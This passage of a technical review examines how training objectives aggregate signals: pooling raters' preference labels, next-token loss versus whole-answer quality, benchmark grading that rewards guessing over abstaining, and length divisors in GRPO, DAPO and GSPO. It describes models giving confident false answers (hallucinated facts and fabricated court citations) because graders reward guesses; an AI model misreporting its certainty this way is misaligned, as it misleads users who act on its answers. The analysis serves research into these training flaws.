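Most datasets can't support such a check. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), a study of labels for hateful posts, acknowledges that with three raters per post, a 2–1 split could mean that one rater misread the post.

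Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, compared expert and crowdworker labels on MultiPref, where two experts and two crowdworkers labelled each pair. The two experts gave different labels on 50.1% of pairs. On the 2,885 pairs where the experts agreed with each other and so did the crowdworkers, the two groups picked opposite winners 9.2% of the time. Chance could explain these reversals. Leaving ties aside, if all four raters came from the same population and each had an 18% chance of picking the less popular answer, we would expect about the same rate. The result shows that the labels depend on who happens to give them, but not that the two groups want different things.

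Averages can hide this dependence. Jha ranked six language models by the experts' labels and then by the crowdworkers' labels, and the order was the same. Jha estimated that switching groups would have changed at least one model's rank 28% of the time with six models and 86% of the time with ten.

### Evidence from trained models

If raters split evenly on a pair, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores are equal. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that real reward models instead favoured one reply about as strongly on divisive pairs as on pairs where raters agreed, even when trained on every individual label. In one model, trained to predict helpfulness ratings from combined labels, the two replies' scores differed by an average of 1.57 points where raters agreed and 1.22 where they disagreed. Taking the majority's choice explains part of this, because it removes the split before training begins,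 but it can't explain the results for models trained on individual labels. Those models may not have learned to predict from the text which pairs would divide people. If so, they failed to estimate the Borda score correctly, which is a different problem from Borda being the wrong rule.

Groups that supply few labels also seem to fare worse. *MixDPO* (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO and measured how strongly it favoured the replies chosen by people at different levels of education. On two datasets, the model tended to favour the choices of under-represented groups less strongly. However, it also had fewer examples of those groups' preferences to learn from, which could produce the same result even if their preferences did not conflict with those of other groups.

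In the largest study, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), Zhang, Milli and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For each everyday prompt, participants chose between answers that expressed different values, such as religious or secular comfort for someone who is grieving. The researchers gave the same prompts to 21 language models in public use. Preferences varied widely within every country, but the models' answers in English almost all leaned towards secular values and self-expression, and matched only 41% of people's preferences.

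That is what one would expect if training had averaged away minorities, but the study didn't compare the models before and after preference training. It also found another cause. When a model wrote four candidate answers in the usual way, at least one expressed traditional values only 15% of the time, so labellers could seldom choose one. Four standard ways of adapting a model did poorly at learning traditional preferences from these candidates, even when the candidates came from 21 different models. When the researchers asked one model for four answers representing diverse values, the figure rose to 60%, and all four methods did better. The obstacle there was the set of candidates rather than the aggregation rule, since no rule can recover a preference for an answer that labellers were never shown.

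The claim that pooling real people's labels has made a deployed chatbot worse is therefore still a conjecture. It is well documented that people disagree, and the theorems show what can happen when their labels are pooled. But none of these studies trained two chatbots on the same people's labels with different aggregation rules and then asked each group which chatbot served it better.

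## Next-token loss and the quality of the whole answer

Next-token training combines scores too, by adding up the losses on single tokens. For a prompt $x$ and a reference answer $y$ of $T$ tokens, this loss, known as cross-entropy, is

$$L(x,y)=-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before $y_t$. Every token of the reference has the same weight, whether it is a comma or the dose in a medical answer, but a deployer judges the answer as a whole.

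### One decisive token in a hundred

Suppose a reference answer has 100 tokens and only one of them, the number in the final result, decides whether the answer is right. Two models give these probabilities to the reference tokens:

| Model | Each of the other 99 tokens | Decisive token | Loss from the 99 | Loss from the decisive token | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99 | 0.4 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.91 |
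| B | 0.97 | 0.9 | 3.02 | 0.11 | 3.12 |

Model A has the lower loss, but a deployer who samples gets the right number 40% of the time from A and 90% of the time from B. If A puts the remaining 0.6 of its probability at the decisive token on a single wrong number, a deployer who always takes the most probable token gets a wrong answer from A and a right one from B.

The log-probabilities of the tokens sum to the log-probability of the whole answer, so scoring tokens one at a time is not the source of the mismatch. Model A reproduces the reference word for word about 15% of the time and model B about 4%, so A is better at what the loss measures. But the deployer would accept any wording with the right number in it, and most of B's loss could come from harmless variation, such as writing "so" where the reference has "thus".

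A model that assigned a probability of 0.99 to the ordinary tokens and 0.9 to the decisive one would have a loss of 1.10 and beat both. Chaudhari and colleagues explain that minimising cross-entropy amounts to minimising the KL divergence between the training text and the model, so a flexible enough model with unlimited data would match the text. The conflict arises when a model can gain accuracy in one place only by losing some in another.

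### Giving decisive tokens more weight

In the example, counting the decisive token 2.5 times is enough to put B ahead. To do this, the developer has to know which token is decisive, and sometimes the format of the answer makes that clear. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) trains a model to flag unsafe content. The model's outputs contain long passages of reasoning and repeated formatting, followed by a label such as "unsafe". Under the ordinary average, the reasoning and formatting can outweigh the label, so the method averages the loss within each component separately and then combines the results. *Balanced Thinking* (2026) similarly averages the loss on the reasoning and the answer separately for models that work with images, and gives the reasoning more weight early in training. In the example, if the 99 ordinary tokens were one component and the decisive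 token another, with equal weight, A's loss would be 0.93 and B's would be 0.14.

When the format gives no clue, developers have tried to infer a token's importance from the model's own predictions. *PriFT* (2026) describes several such schemes, some of which conflict. Dynamic Fine-Tuning multiplies each token's loss by the probability the model currently gives that token, so A's decisive token would count for less than half as much as its neighbours. Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning gives more weight to tokens where the model is uncertain, which would favour the decisive one. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cautions against relying on probability or loss alone, because a low probability can mark either a hard step in the reasoning or noise, such as a misprint in the reference text.

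Another proposal replaces the sum with a loss on the whole sequence. *Alpha Diffusion Language Models* (2026), which concerns models that fill in many masked tokens at once, uses

$$\frac{1-p^{\alpha}}{\alpha}$$

where $p$ is the joint probability of all the missing tokens. As α approaches 0 this becomes ordinary cross-entropy, and for any positive α it no longer splits into separate token losses. It would not help with the decisive token, though. The loss depends only on $p$, so A's 15% would still beat B's 4%. What α changes is how much one text counts relative to another, much as the function $h(p)$ did for problems of different difficulty.

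### Reference text in training, the model's own text in use

In ordinary next-token training, the model predicts each token from the reference text before it, a practice known as teacher forcing. The loss is therefore an average over prefixes that people wrote, whereas in use the model has to continue its own text. After a mistake, it is continuing a kind of text it seldom saw in training, so another mistake may become more likely.

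A well-known calculation, which *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) credits to Yann LeCun, suggests that even a small error rate per token makes long answers unlikely to be right. If each token has an independent chance $e$ of being wrong, an answer of $n$ tokens is right with probability $(1-e)^n$. With $e=0.001$, that probability is about 0.37 for 1,000 tokens and 0.00005 for 10,000.

*Beyond Exponential Decay* objects that the errors are not independent, because a model can look back over what it has written. It cites observations of error rates that fall at some points in a text, which would be hard to explain if errors only accumulated. The result is in fact very sensitive to the assumptions. All four rows below have an average of one error per thousand tokens:

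| Assumption | Right answers of 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|
| Errors are independent and each one is fatal | 37% |
| Only 50 of the 1,000 tokens matter | 95% |
| The model corrects 90% of its errors | 90% |
| Errors come 20 at a time in the same answers | 95% |

Reasoning models solve many competition problems with answers of 10,000 tokens or more. If errors were independent and each one ruined the answer, a model that succeeded 60% of the time at that length could make only about one error in 20,000 tokens. Either errors are that rare or, more plausibly, many of them are harmless or get corrected.

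*The Architecture of Errors* (2026) reviews earlier tests and argues that accuracy falls as a model has to combine more facts or steps, and that the number of tokens matters much less. In one of these tests, most models did well on questions that needed a single fact, with texts of up to 4,000 tokens. That test varied the length of the input, so it is only indirect evidence about long answers.

Dependence between errors can also push accuracy below what the simple formula predicts. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) gave models repetitive tasks with one correct output. The share of fully correct sequences stayed near 100% at short lengths, then dropped to zero faster than an exponential would, because earlier mistakes affected the error rate at later steps. A prefix mismatch should produce this pattern, but the study tested finished models and did not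 vary their training.

*Matching Features, Not Tokens* (Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues, 2026) describes more direct evidence of drift from a 2019 test by Braverman and colleagues. A model that had learned the distribution of text perfectly would be equally uncertain, on average, about the tenth token it generates and the thousandth. In real models, uncertainty grew as they generated more text, even when their loss on reference text was low.

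### The most probable translation can be empty

Machine translation revealed another gap between likelihood and quality. Translation programs commonly look for the output with the highest total log-probability. They use beam search, which extends a fixed number of partial translations one token at a time and keeps the best. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, wanted to know what the program would find if the search were perfect. Each added token can only lower the total, so their program could discard any partial translation as soon as its score fell below that of the best complete one. They ran it on 2,169 sentences from English to German. BLEU measures overlap with a human translation:

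| Search | BLEU | Sentences where it missed the most probable output | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the likeliest next token | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam search, 10 candidates | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

For more than half the sentences, and almost all of those longer than 40 tokens, the model's most probable output was an empty translation. Its translations had been good only because the search failed to find these empty outputs. *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) shows a more gradual version of this problem, in which quality peaks at a beam width of 10 and then falls as wider beams find shorter translations.

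Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.0001 to stopping immediately, which produces an empty translation, and a good translation has 30 tokens with an average (geometric mean) probability of 0.7. The good translation then has a probability of $0.7^{30}\approx0.00002$, so the empty one is over four times as likely. Thousands of good translations may still share nearly all the probability, and a deployer who samples from the model would get an empty translation about once in 10,000 attempts. Next-token loss fits the model to the whole distribution, which doesn't ensure that the single most likely string is a good one.

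Stahlberg and Byrne nevertheless regard the empty translations as a failure of the model, which should have given them far less probability. Simple fixes only partly helped. When they excluded very short outputs, exact search still found translations that were too short. Dividing each translation's score by its length corrected the lengths. On about half of the test sentences, this raised BLEU from 27.2 to 36.4, but beam search without the correction scored 37.0. A stronger model still gave the empty output the highest probability for 25.8% of sentences.

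This is solid evidence, graded "trained language model in an experiment", that a model can assign a higher likelihood to a worse answer. It doesn't establish why. Stahlberg and Byrne list several proposed causes, including poor calibration, noisy training data and the way the model normalises its probabilities at each token, but they did not train a model with a different loss to compare these causes.

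### What training on whole answers repairs

Reinforcement learning removes two of these problems at once. The model trains on text that it wrote itself, and the reward can depend on whether the whole answer is right. In the 100-token example, B would earn an average of 0.9 and A 0.4. (How the algorithm then averages over tokens raises questions of its own.)

An early demonstration came from *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (2020), in which Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to summarise Reddit posts. People preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback to the human-written references 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger trained only to imitate references. The result doesn't isolate the effect of the loss, because the smaller model had also learned from thousands of human comparisons that the larger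 one never received.

Jelassi and colleagues found that loss and accuracy ranked two trained models in opposite orders. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on programming problems in two ways. Next-token training lowered the cross-entropy on new examples, but reinforcement learning with automatic checks scored higher on HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, even though it raised the cross-entropy above its starting value. Here too, the second method had extra information, since the checks showed which programs worked.

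Their own method, energy-based fine-tuning, needs no such check. The model writes several short continuations of a reference text. A frozen copy of the original model turns each continuation into a list of numbers, $\phi$, taken from its internal layers, and training reduces

$$\Big\|\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\phi(\hat y)\big]-\phi(y)\Big\|^2$$

where $y$ is the true continuation and $\hat y$ the model's. A synonym in the right place should change $\phi$ less than a wrong number does. On programming and translation tasks, this gave more accurate answers than next-token training and about the same accuracy as reinforcement learning. The continuations were only 8 tokens long, yet the benefit persisted in much longer outputs.

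Both methods used the same reference texts, so the comparison with next-token training is fairly good evidence that the objective matters. The two goals can also be compatible, since the new method reached a lower cross-entropy on new text than training on cross-entropy did. The practical version of the method includes next-token loss as a second term, which may explain some of that result. *Reinforced Fast Weights via Next-Sequence Prediction* (2026) takes a related approach, rewarding continuations of several tokens at points where the model is uncertain.

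DPO also compares whole replies, but it can make the preferred reply less likely, because its loss depends only on the gap between the two replies' values of $h$ (β times the change in log-probability since training began). Suppose both replies start with a log-probability of −50 and β is 0.1:

| | Chosen reply | Rejected reply | Gap in $h$ | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −50 | −50 | 0 | 0.69 |
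| After training | −60 | −80 | 2 | 0.13 |

The loss has fallen by four fifths, but the chosen reply is now about 22,000 times less likely than before. The probability that the chosen and rejected replies lost has gone to other replies that nobody compared.

*Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) calls this likelihood displacement and produced it even when training on one prompt with single-token replies. When the chosen and rejected tokens were close in meaning, the tokens that gained the most probability were often opposite in meaning to the chosen one. For example, a model trained to prefer "No" to "Never" could become more likely to write "Yes". *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that the probabilities of both chosen and rejected replies dropped sharply on test data as well as training data.

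*Unintentional Unalignment* acknowledges that displacement is not always harmful. If the probability moves to other good replies, users lose nothing. But the loss is the same whether the probability moves to good replies or bad ones. Adding the next-token loss on the chosen reply is a natural safeguard because it directly pushes up that reply's probability.

### Why a pretrained model guesses

Next-token training also favors guessing over saying "I don't know". Suppose a training text gives the birthday of somebody who hasn't appeared earlier in the model's training. A model that spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates has a loss of $\ln365\approx5.9$ on the date. One that gives 99% to "I don't know" and spreads the remaining 1% evenly over the dates has a loss of 10.5. The first model has the lower loss, but a deployer would generally prefer the second, because a date sampled from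 the first would be wrong 364 times in 365.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, turn this intuition into a theorem. They relate writing to a simpler task, deciding whether a given statement is valid. Half of the test statements are true ones from the training distribution and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can act as a classifier for this task by accepting the statements to which it gives more than a certain probability. If $V$ is the set of valid statements and $E$ the set of plausible errors, then

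$$\text{error rate in writing}\;\ge\;2\times\text{error rate in classifying}-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta$$

Here δ measures miscalibration, the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and how often those statements occur in the text. If δ is small, a model that cannot tell true birthdays from false ones will often write false ones.

Cross-entropy keeps δ small. Kalai and colleagues consider multiplying the probabilities of all accepted statements by a factor $s$, then rescaling so that all probabilities again sum to 1. They show that at $s=1$ the slope of the loss with respect to $s$ has size δ. If δ is not zero, a small change in $s$ lowers the loss, so training has not finished.

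For facts with no pattern behind them, the lower bound on a pretrained model's error rate depends on the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The full formula subtracts small corrections, which lower the bound to about 18% for a perfectly calibrated model with 100 million training examples and 364 wrong dates for each person. The bound holds even if the training text contains no errors and includes many honest statements of ignorance.

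The theorem would apply equally to a model that assigned probabilities to whole documents, so the cause of hallucination is the goal of matching the distribution of text, not predicting one token at a time. The theorem also doesn't make hallucination inevitable. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program with a calculator and a fixed database of answers, which otherwise outputs "I don't know", never hallucinates, though it would predict text very poorly.

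*Stemming Hallucination in Language Models Using a Licensing Oracle* (2025) instead names the transformer architecture itself as the root cause of hallucination, and cites a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can avoid hallucinating on every input. According to *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), that proof defines a hallucination as any inconsistency between the model's output and the true answer. By that definition, "I don't know" is a hallucination whenever an answer exists. Kalai and colleagues count it as a valid response, so the proof doesn't contradict them.

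### Tests that reward a guess

Later training could in principle teach a model to admit ignorance, and Kalai and colleagues have a separate explanation for why it often doesn't. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A guess then has some chance of a point and "I don't know" has none, so guessing is always at least as good. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine give no credit for abstaining. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The last row is added here:

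| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| No answer | 52% | 1% |
| Right minus wrong | −4 | −51 |

o4-mini scores slightly better on accuracy but is much worse for almost any user who acts on its answers. The evaluation therefore departs from what users value, whatever loss the developer trained on. The grader scores individual answers wrongly because it treats a harmless "I don't know" like a false statement, so using the same grader to supply the reward creates a reward error. The grader can also affect a model that never trains on its scores, if developers use benchmark scores to choose between candidate models.

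As a remedy, Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target $t$ in each question. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points, which is 3 points at $t=0.75$. If the model's chance of being right is $p$, answering has an expected score of $p-(1-p)\,t/(1-t)$, which is positive exactly when $p>t$.

Co-author Santosh Vempala called the original work "entirely theoretical" in a talk. The later version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), adds an experiment on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered the SimpleQA questions, first normally and then with a safeguard that made it abstain if two of its answers disagreed. Under ordinary accuracy scoring, the safeguard reduced errors but lowered every model's score. When the questions stated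 the scoring rule, the safeguard improved the score at every penalty for wrong answers.

The experiment supports the claim that accuracy scores discourage developers from adopting such safeguards, but it does not show that those scores caused the models' overconfidence. Without the safeguard, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9 points, so they would have done better to abstain every time. Telling the models the penalty for a mistake was evidently not enough to make them cautious.

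Changing the benchmarks may not remove other pressures towards confident answers. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that reward models learn to favour confident answers because the people who label the data often do. In an essay on ScienceAlert, Wei Xing adds that users want confident answers to everything and that working out how certain a model is takes more computing. If Xing is right about users, a developer who wants to please them immediately has less reason to change the grading, even if users would later regret relying on a guess.

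Hallucination has harmed users of deployed products. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports that by June 2026 a public tracker had found 1,598 US court cases involving citations fabricated by AI, up from about 200 a year earlier. The models themselves are hallucinating less. The 4.2% in Voss's title is an unreleased Google model's rate on one benchmark, the lowest among models that answered at least 45% of questions correctly. Vladimir Gubailovsky, in the Russian magazine TechInsider, describes a Stanford study in which the newest models hardly ever invented references. Falling rates fit the view that later training can undo much of what pretraining encourages, but they don't show how much of the remaining problem comes from graders.

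Researchers have begun to put the penalty into training. *CalibraRL* (2026) found that models answering from retrieved documents gave many wrong answers with confidence above 0.8. A reward for correctness alone treats these the same as hesitant mistakes, so the method also penalises a mismatch between confidence and correctness. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) observes that a fixed penalty for errors builds in one attitude to risk, although a doctor and a quiz player need different ones. An earlier attempt to train on confidence targets stated in the prompt had failed to make behaviour vary with the target. The newer method trains the model to decide for itself, given the stated target, whether to answer or abstain.

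## How length weighting in reinforcement learning changes what is learned

A checking program gives one reward to a whole answer, but training changes the probabilities of individual tokens. GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so a 5,000-token answer adds 5,000 terms to the loss and a 500-token answer adds 500. The choice of what to divide these sums by determines how much each answer counts.

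### Three divisors

Suppose a model writes $G$ answers to a prompt, and answer $i$ has $T_i$ tokens and advantage $A_i$. Leaving out clipping, the update is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{G}w_i\,A_i\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x,y_{i,<t})$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of each token in answer $i$. The original GRPO averages over the tokens of each answer and then over answers. *DAPO* averages over all the tokens in the group. Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO done right", divides by a constant $L$ such as the token limit. It comes from Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*. The weights are

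$$w_i^{\text{GRPO}}=\frac{1}{G\,T_i},\qquad w_i^{\text{DAPO}}=\frac{1}{\sum_j T_j},\qquad w_i^{\text{Dr. GRPO}}=\frac{1}{G\,L}$$

Take a group with two right answers of 1,000 tokens each and two wrong answers, one of 500 tokens and one of 5,000. After the usual rescaling, the right answers have an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. With $L=8{,}000$, the two wrong answers get these weights:

| Divisor | Each token of the 500-token answer | Each token of the 5,000-token answer | Share of the group's total weight: 500 tokens | Share of the group's total weight: 5,000 tokens |
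|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each answer's length (GRPO) | 0.0005 | 0.00005 | 25% | 25% |
| All tokens in the group (DAPO) | 0.00013 | 0.00013 | 7% | 67% |
| A constant (Dr. GRPO) | 0.00003 | 0.00003 | 7% | 67% |

GRPO divides each answer's loss by the answer's length, so training penalises each token of a wrong answer a tenth as much if the answer is ten times as long. This discourages long wrong answers less than short ones. The other two divisors weight all tokens in the group equally.

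DAPO and Dr. GRPO still weight tokens differently across prompts. If the answers to another prompt total 75,000 tokens, DAPO gives each of those tokens a tenth of the weight of a token in this group, while Dr. GRPO gives it the same weight. *λ-GRPO* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) puts all three methods into one formula but leaves Dr. GRPO out of its experiments because, within a group, it equals DAPO times a constant. That constant is the group's mean answer length, which varies between prompts. Averaging over the whole batch of prompts removes this difference.

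### The objective that division by length creates

In the exact gradient of the expected reward, every token of an answer has the same weight. Dividing by a constant therefore changes only the size of the update, but dividing by $T_i$ changes what training maximises. Let $b$ be the model's current success rate on a prompt. Without clipping or rescaling by the standard deviation, GRPO's expected update is proportional to the gradient of

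$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{R(y)-b}{T(y)}\right]$$

with $b$ held fixed. A wrong answer contributes $-b/T$ and a right one $(1-b)/T$. As in Fatemi and colleagues' analysis of PPO, this favours long wrong answers and short right ones. Subtracting a baseline normally leaves the expected gradient unchanged, but here the subtracted amount, $b/T$, depends on the answer.

This can reverse a ranking. Suppose a model is right half the time, so $b=0.5$, and training could move it towards a policy that rambles when it is wrong:

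| Policy | Share right | Length when right | Length when wrong | Score with division by length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 50% | 1,000 | 500 | −0.00025 |
| Rambling | 40% | 1,000 | 5,000 | +0.00014 |

Training moves the model towards rambling, although a deployer who wants right answers would keep the current policy. If the objective divided by a constant instead of by response length, the current policy would score higher than the rambling one.

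PPO's formula doesn't divide by length, but Liu, Chen and colleagues found that the PPO code in five open-source projects does, including some code older than GRPO. They suspect the division came from pretraining code. Pretraining code packs text into contexts of fixed length, so averaging over tokens divides by a constant. In reinforcement learning, answers vary in length, so the same averaging introduces a bias.

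### Wrong answers that grow longer

DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero with reinforcement learning directly after pretraining, and the model's answers grew steadily longer during this training. Many researchers took the growth as a sign that the model was learning to reason. Liu, Chen and colleagues argue that GRPO's division by answer length may have caused some of it.

Qwen2.5-1.5B was trained on competition mathematics with GRPO and, in a separate run, with Dr. GRPO. Answers grew longer in both runs while the reward was rising, but after it levelled off they kept growing only with GRPO. On five sets of test problems, wrong answers were substantially shorter with Dr. GRPO, and accuracy was about the same. In a comparison on a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, runaway length also occurred only with GRPO.

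These results fit the formula, but Dr. GRPO removes both the division by response length and the division by the standard deviation of rewards. The second change alters how much each problem counts, which could also affect length if hard problems tend to produce long wrong answers. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the improvement came from removing the length divisor.

*On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota, 2026) compared several ways of controlling length while keeping the rest of the training the same. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, training was unstable with GRPO and DRPO, two methods that divide by each answer's length, and wrong answers became much longer than right ones. Both methods trained stably on a model that had already learned to reason from a larger model's answers.

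Nohara and colleagues attribute the difference to how much answer lengths varied. Greater variation makes the weights more unequal. For the base model, the standard deviation of lengths on a single problem was 1.10 times the mean, compared with 0.45 for the other model. The explanation is plausible, but the two models differ in many other ways.

Other experiments suggest that the treatment of wrong answers affects length. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) derives the same bias and tests a simpler fine-tuning method, which gave longer outputs when it used both right and wrong answers than when it used only right ones. Nohara and colleagues also tried training on only the shortest eight of every 16 answers, a published method for making models more concise, but answers became longer. They suspect this happened because long wrong answers were excluded and so no longer penalized.

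The evidence that dividing by length favours long wrong answers comes from experiments on trained language models. The direction of the effect is well supported, but its size depends on the model.

### Giving long answers more weight

*DAPO* gives two reasons for averaging over all the tokens in a group. With GRPO's divisor, the model learns too little from good long answers, and training does too little to suppress the gibberish and repetition common in bad long ones. In its experiments, answer length and the randomness of the model's choices rose more healthily with the new average. Adding it barely changed accuracy, but the researchers valued the steadier training.

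Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) say in *Balanced Aggregation* that counting every token equally introduces a bias. The total weight of the right answers is then proportional to their average length, and the same is true of the wrong answers. In the example with four answers, the right answers average 1,000 tokens and the wrong ones 2,750, so the wrong answers get 2.75 times as much weight. However, the exact gradient of the expected reward has the same property, so the imbalance doesn't mean that training optimizes the wrong objective, though it can still make training noisy.

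*EviRover* (2026), which trains an agent to examine images in several steps, similarly objects that a few very long attempts can dominate an update. In the example, one of the four answers has two thirds of the weight, so by a standard measure the group is worth only about two equally weighted answers.

Huang and colleagues' remedy is to average over the tokens of right and wrong answers separately, then weight the two averages by the number of answers in each group. They tested it with two models and two sets of training problems. The method had the highest average accuracy at the end of training in three of the four combinations, but the highest peak score during training in only two.

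### Listing objects in a crowded picture

Dividing by length also affects tasks other than reasoning. *Falcon Perception-HD* (Chaybouti, Dahou and colleagues, 2026) describes a 600-million-parameter model trained to list the objects in an image one after another. The model loses 1 point for each object it misses and 0.3 for each false one. A complete list for a crowded scene can be ten times as long as an incomplete one, and Chaybouti and colleagues argue that dividing by length therefore discourages the model from reporting more objects.

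The formula supports a slightly weaker claim. Suppose every reported object is real and each takes the same number of tokens. If the lists in a group contain $\bar n$ objects on average, a list of $n$ objects has an advantage proportional to $n-\bar n$. Dividing by length gives a score proportional to

$$1-\frac{\bar n}{n}$$

The score still rises with the list's length $n$, but each extra object adds less. With $\bar n=200$, going from 200 to 300 objects adds 0.33 and going from 300 to 400 adds 0.17. With a constant divisor, both steps would add the same amount.

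Chaybouti and colleagues compared two runs that differed only in the divisor. They measured F1, which combines the share of real objects that the model found with the share of reported objects that were real:

| Objects in the scene | Before reinforcement learning | Divided by each answer's length | Divided by a constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–100 | 78.7 | 80.6 | 80.2 |
| 100–200 | 76.5 | 81.4 | 80.4 |
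| 200–300 | 67.4 | 78.7 | 74.5 |
| More than 300 | 55.9 | 61.2 | 69.8 |

Dividing by a constant worked much better than dividing by length for the most crowded scenes, as expected from the argument about length. But dividing by length was 4.2 points better for scenes with 200 to 300 objects, where the same argument should also apply. Each method was run only once, so chance could account for part of either gap. The results also don't include how many objects each model listed, so they are only indirect evidence that dividing by length led to shorter lists. The comparison does isolate the effect of the divisor, which Dr. GRPO's own experiments did not.

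### Token ratios and a reward for the whole answer

A second mismatch between tokens and answers arises when training reuses data. Developers often generate a large batch of answers and then make several updates from it. By the second update, the model is no longer quite the one that wrote the answers. GRPO multiplies each token's advantage by a ratio meant to correct for this:

$$\rho_{i,t}=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x,y_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_{i,t}\mid x,y_{i,<t})}$$

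The reward is for the whole answer, and the ratio that would correct for a whole answer is the product of its token ratios. *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, argues that using the token ratios separately mostly adds noise. Each ratio is based on a single sampled token, the noise builds up over long answers, and clipping makes it worse. The team's training runs sometimes collapsed, and returning to an earlier version of the model and adjusting the settings did not fix the problem.

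Their method, GSPO, uses one ratio per answer, the geometric mean of its token ratios:

$$s_i=\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i\mid x)}\right)^{1/T_i}$$

GSPO also clips whole answers instead of single tokens. If each token in a correct 1,000-token answer has become 0.05% more likely, the whole answer is 1.65 times as likely and $s_i$ is 1.0005. This is above the upper limit of 1.0004 that Zheng and colleagues used for GSPO, so the answer drops out of the update. GRPO, with their limit of 1.27 per token, would keep all of it. If instead only one token has changed, becoming 1.4 times as likely, GRPO drops that token and GSPO keeps the whole answer.

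The instability was worst in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks, called experts. In one such model with 30 billion parameters, each update changed about 10% of the experts used for the same answer, which made the token ratios fluctuate. GRPO needed an extra procedure that recorded the old choice of experts and reused it. Zheng and colleagues report that GSPO trained stably without this procedure and scored higher with the same amount of compute, even though it clipped about a hundred times as many tokens. The Qwen team then used GSPO to train its Qwen3 models.

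This is good evidence that GSPO made training more stable, but weaker evidence for the explanation of why it did. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) trained a model of the same type with GSPO's clipping, once with the answer-level ratio in the update and once without it. The learning curves mostly overlapped, which suggests that most of the benefit came from the clipping. Nohara and colleagues had a similar problem when they used token ratios and made 16 updates from each batch. Answers became shorter and test scores fell. The problem went away when they made only one update per batch, so that the data were never out of date. The collapse therefore seems to be more a failure of optimisation than the result of a wrong aggregation rule.

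### Length bias under GSPO

GSPO changes the ratio but keeps GRPO's divisor. Its gradient for answer $i$ is

$$\frac{s_iA_i}{T_i}\sum_{t}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x,y_{i,<t})$$

so tokens in long answers still count for less. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, argue that the bias is stronger under GSPO. In GRPO, the push towards short right answers and the push towards long wrong ones roughly balance. GSPO clips far more tokens, and with the usual settings it removes more wrong answers than right ones. The right answers then dominate the update, and their bias is towards brevity.

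LUSPO corrects the length weighting by multiplying each answer's term by its length, $T_i$. This cancels the factor $1/T_i$ and gives every token in the group the same weight, apart from the factor $s_i$.

They first showed the problem in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which works with text and images. Under the same conditions, its answers became longer with GRPO and collapsed in length with GSPO. With LUSPO they stayed long. For two text models, the average results were:

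| Model | Answer length, GSPO | Answer length, LUSPO | AIME 2024, GSPO | AIME 2024, LUSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 2,611 | 3,940 | 11.8 | 14.7 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 6,757 | 11,014 | 76.7 | 83.6 |

The direct comparison of GSPO and LUSPO is good evidence that the divisor shortened answers. The evidence that clipping strengthens the bias is weaker, because Liu, Yin and colleagues did not vary clipping separately. The training data also mattered, since the image model's answers no longer collapsed under GSPO after the researchers added a set of harder mathematical problems. LUSPO still scored higher on average, 45.9 against 43.6, so preventing a collapse can't be its only benefit.

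The longer answers also use about 50 to 60% more tokens, and extra length doesn't always improve accuracy. Nohara and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base with token averaging and various length penalties. The best version scored 24.7% on AIME 2024 with answers of about 6,600 tokens. Without a penalty, the model scored 19.5% with answers of more than 12,000 tokens.

### Reward models that prefer long answers

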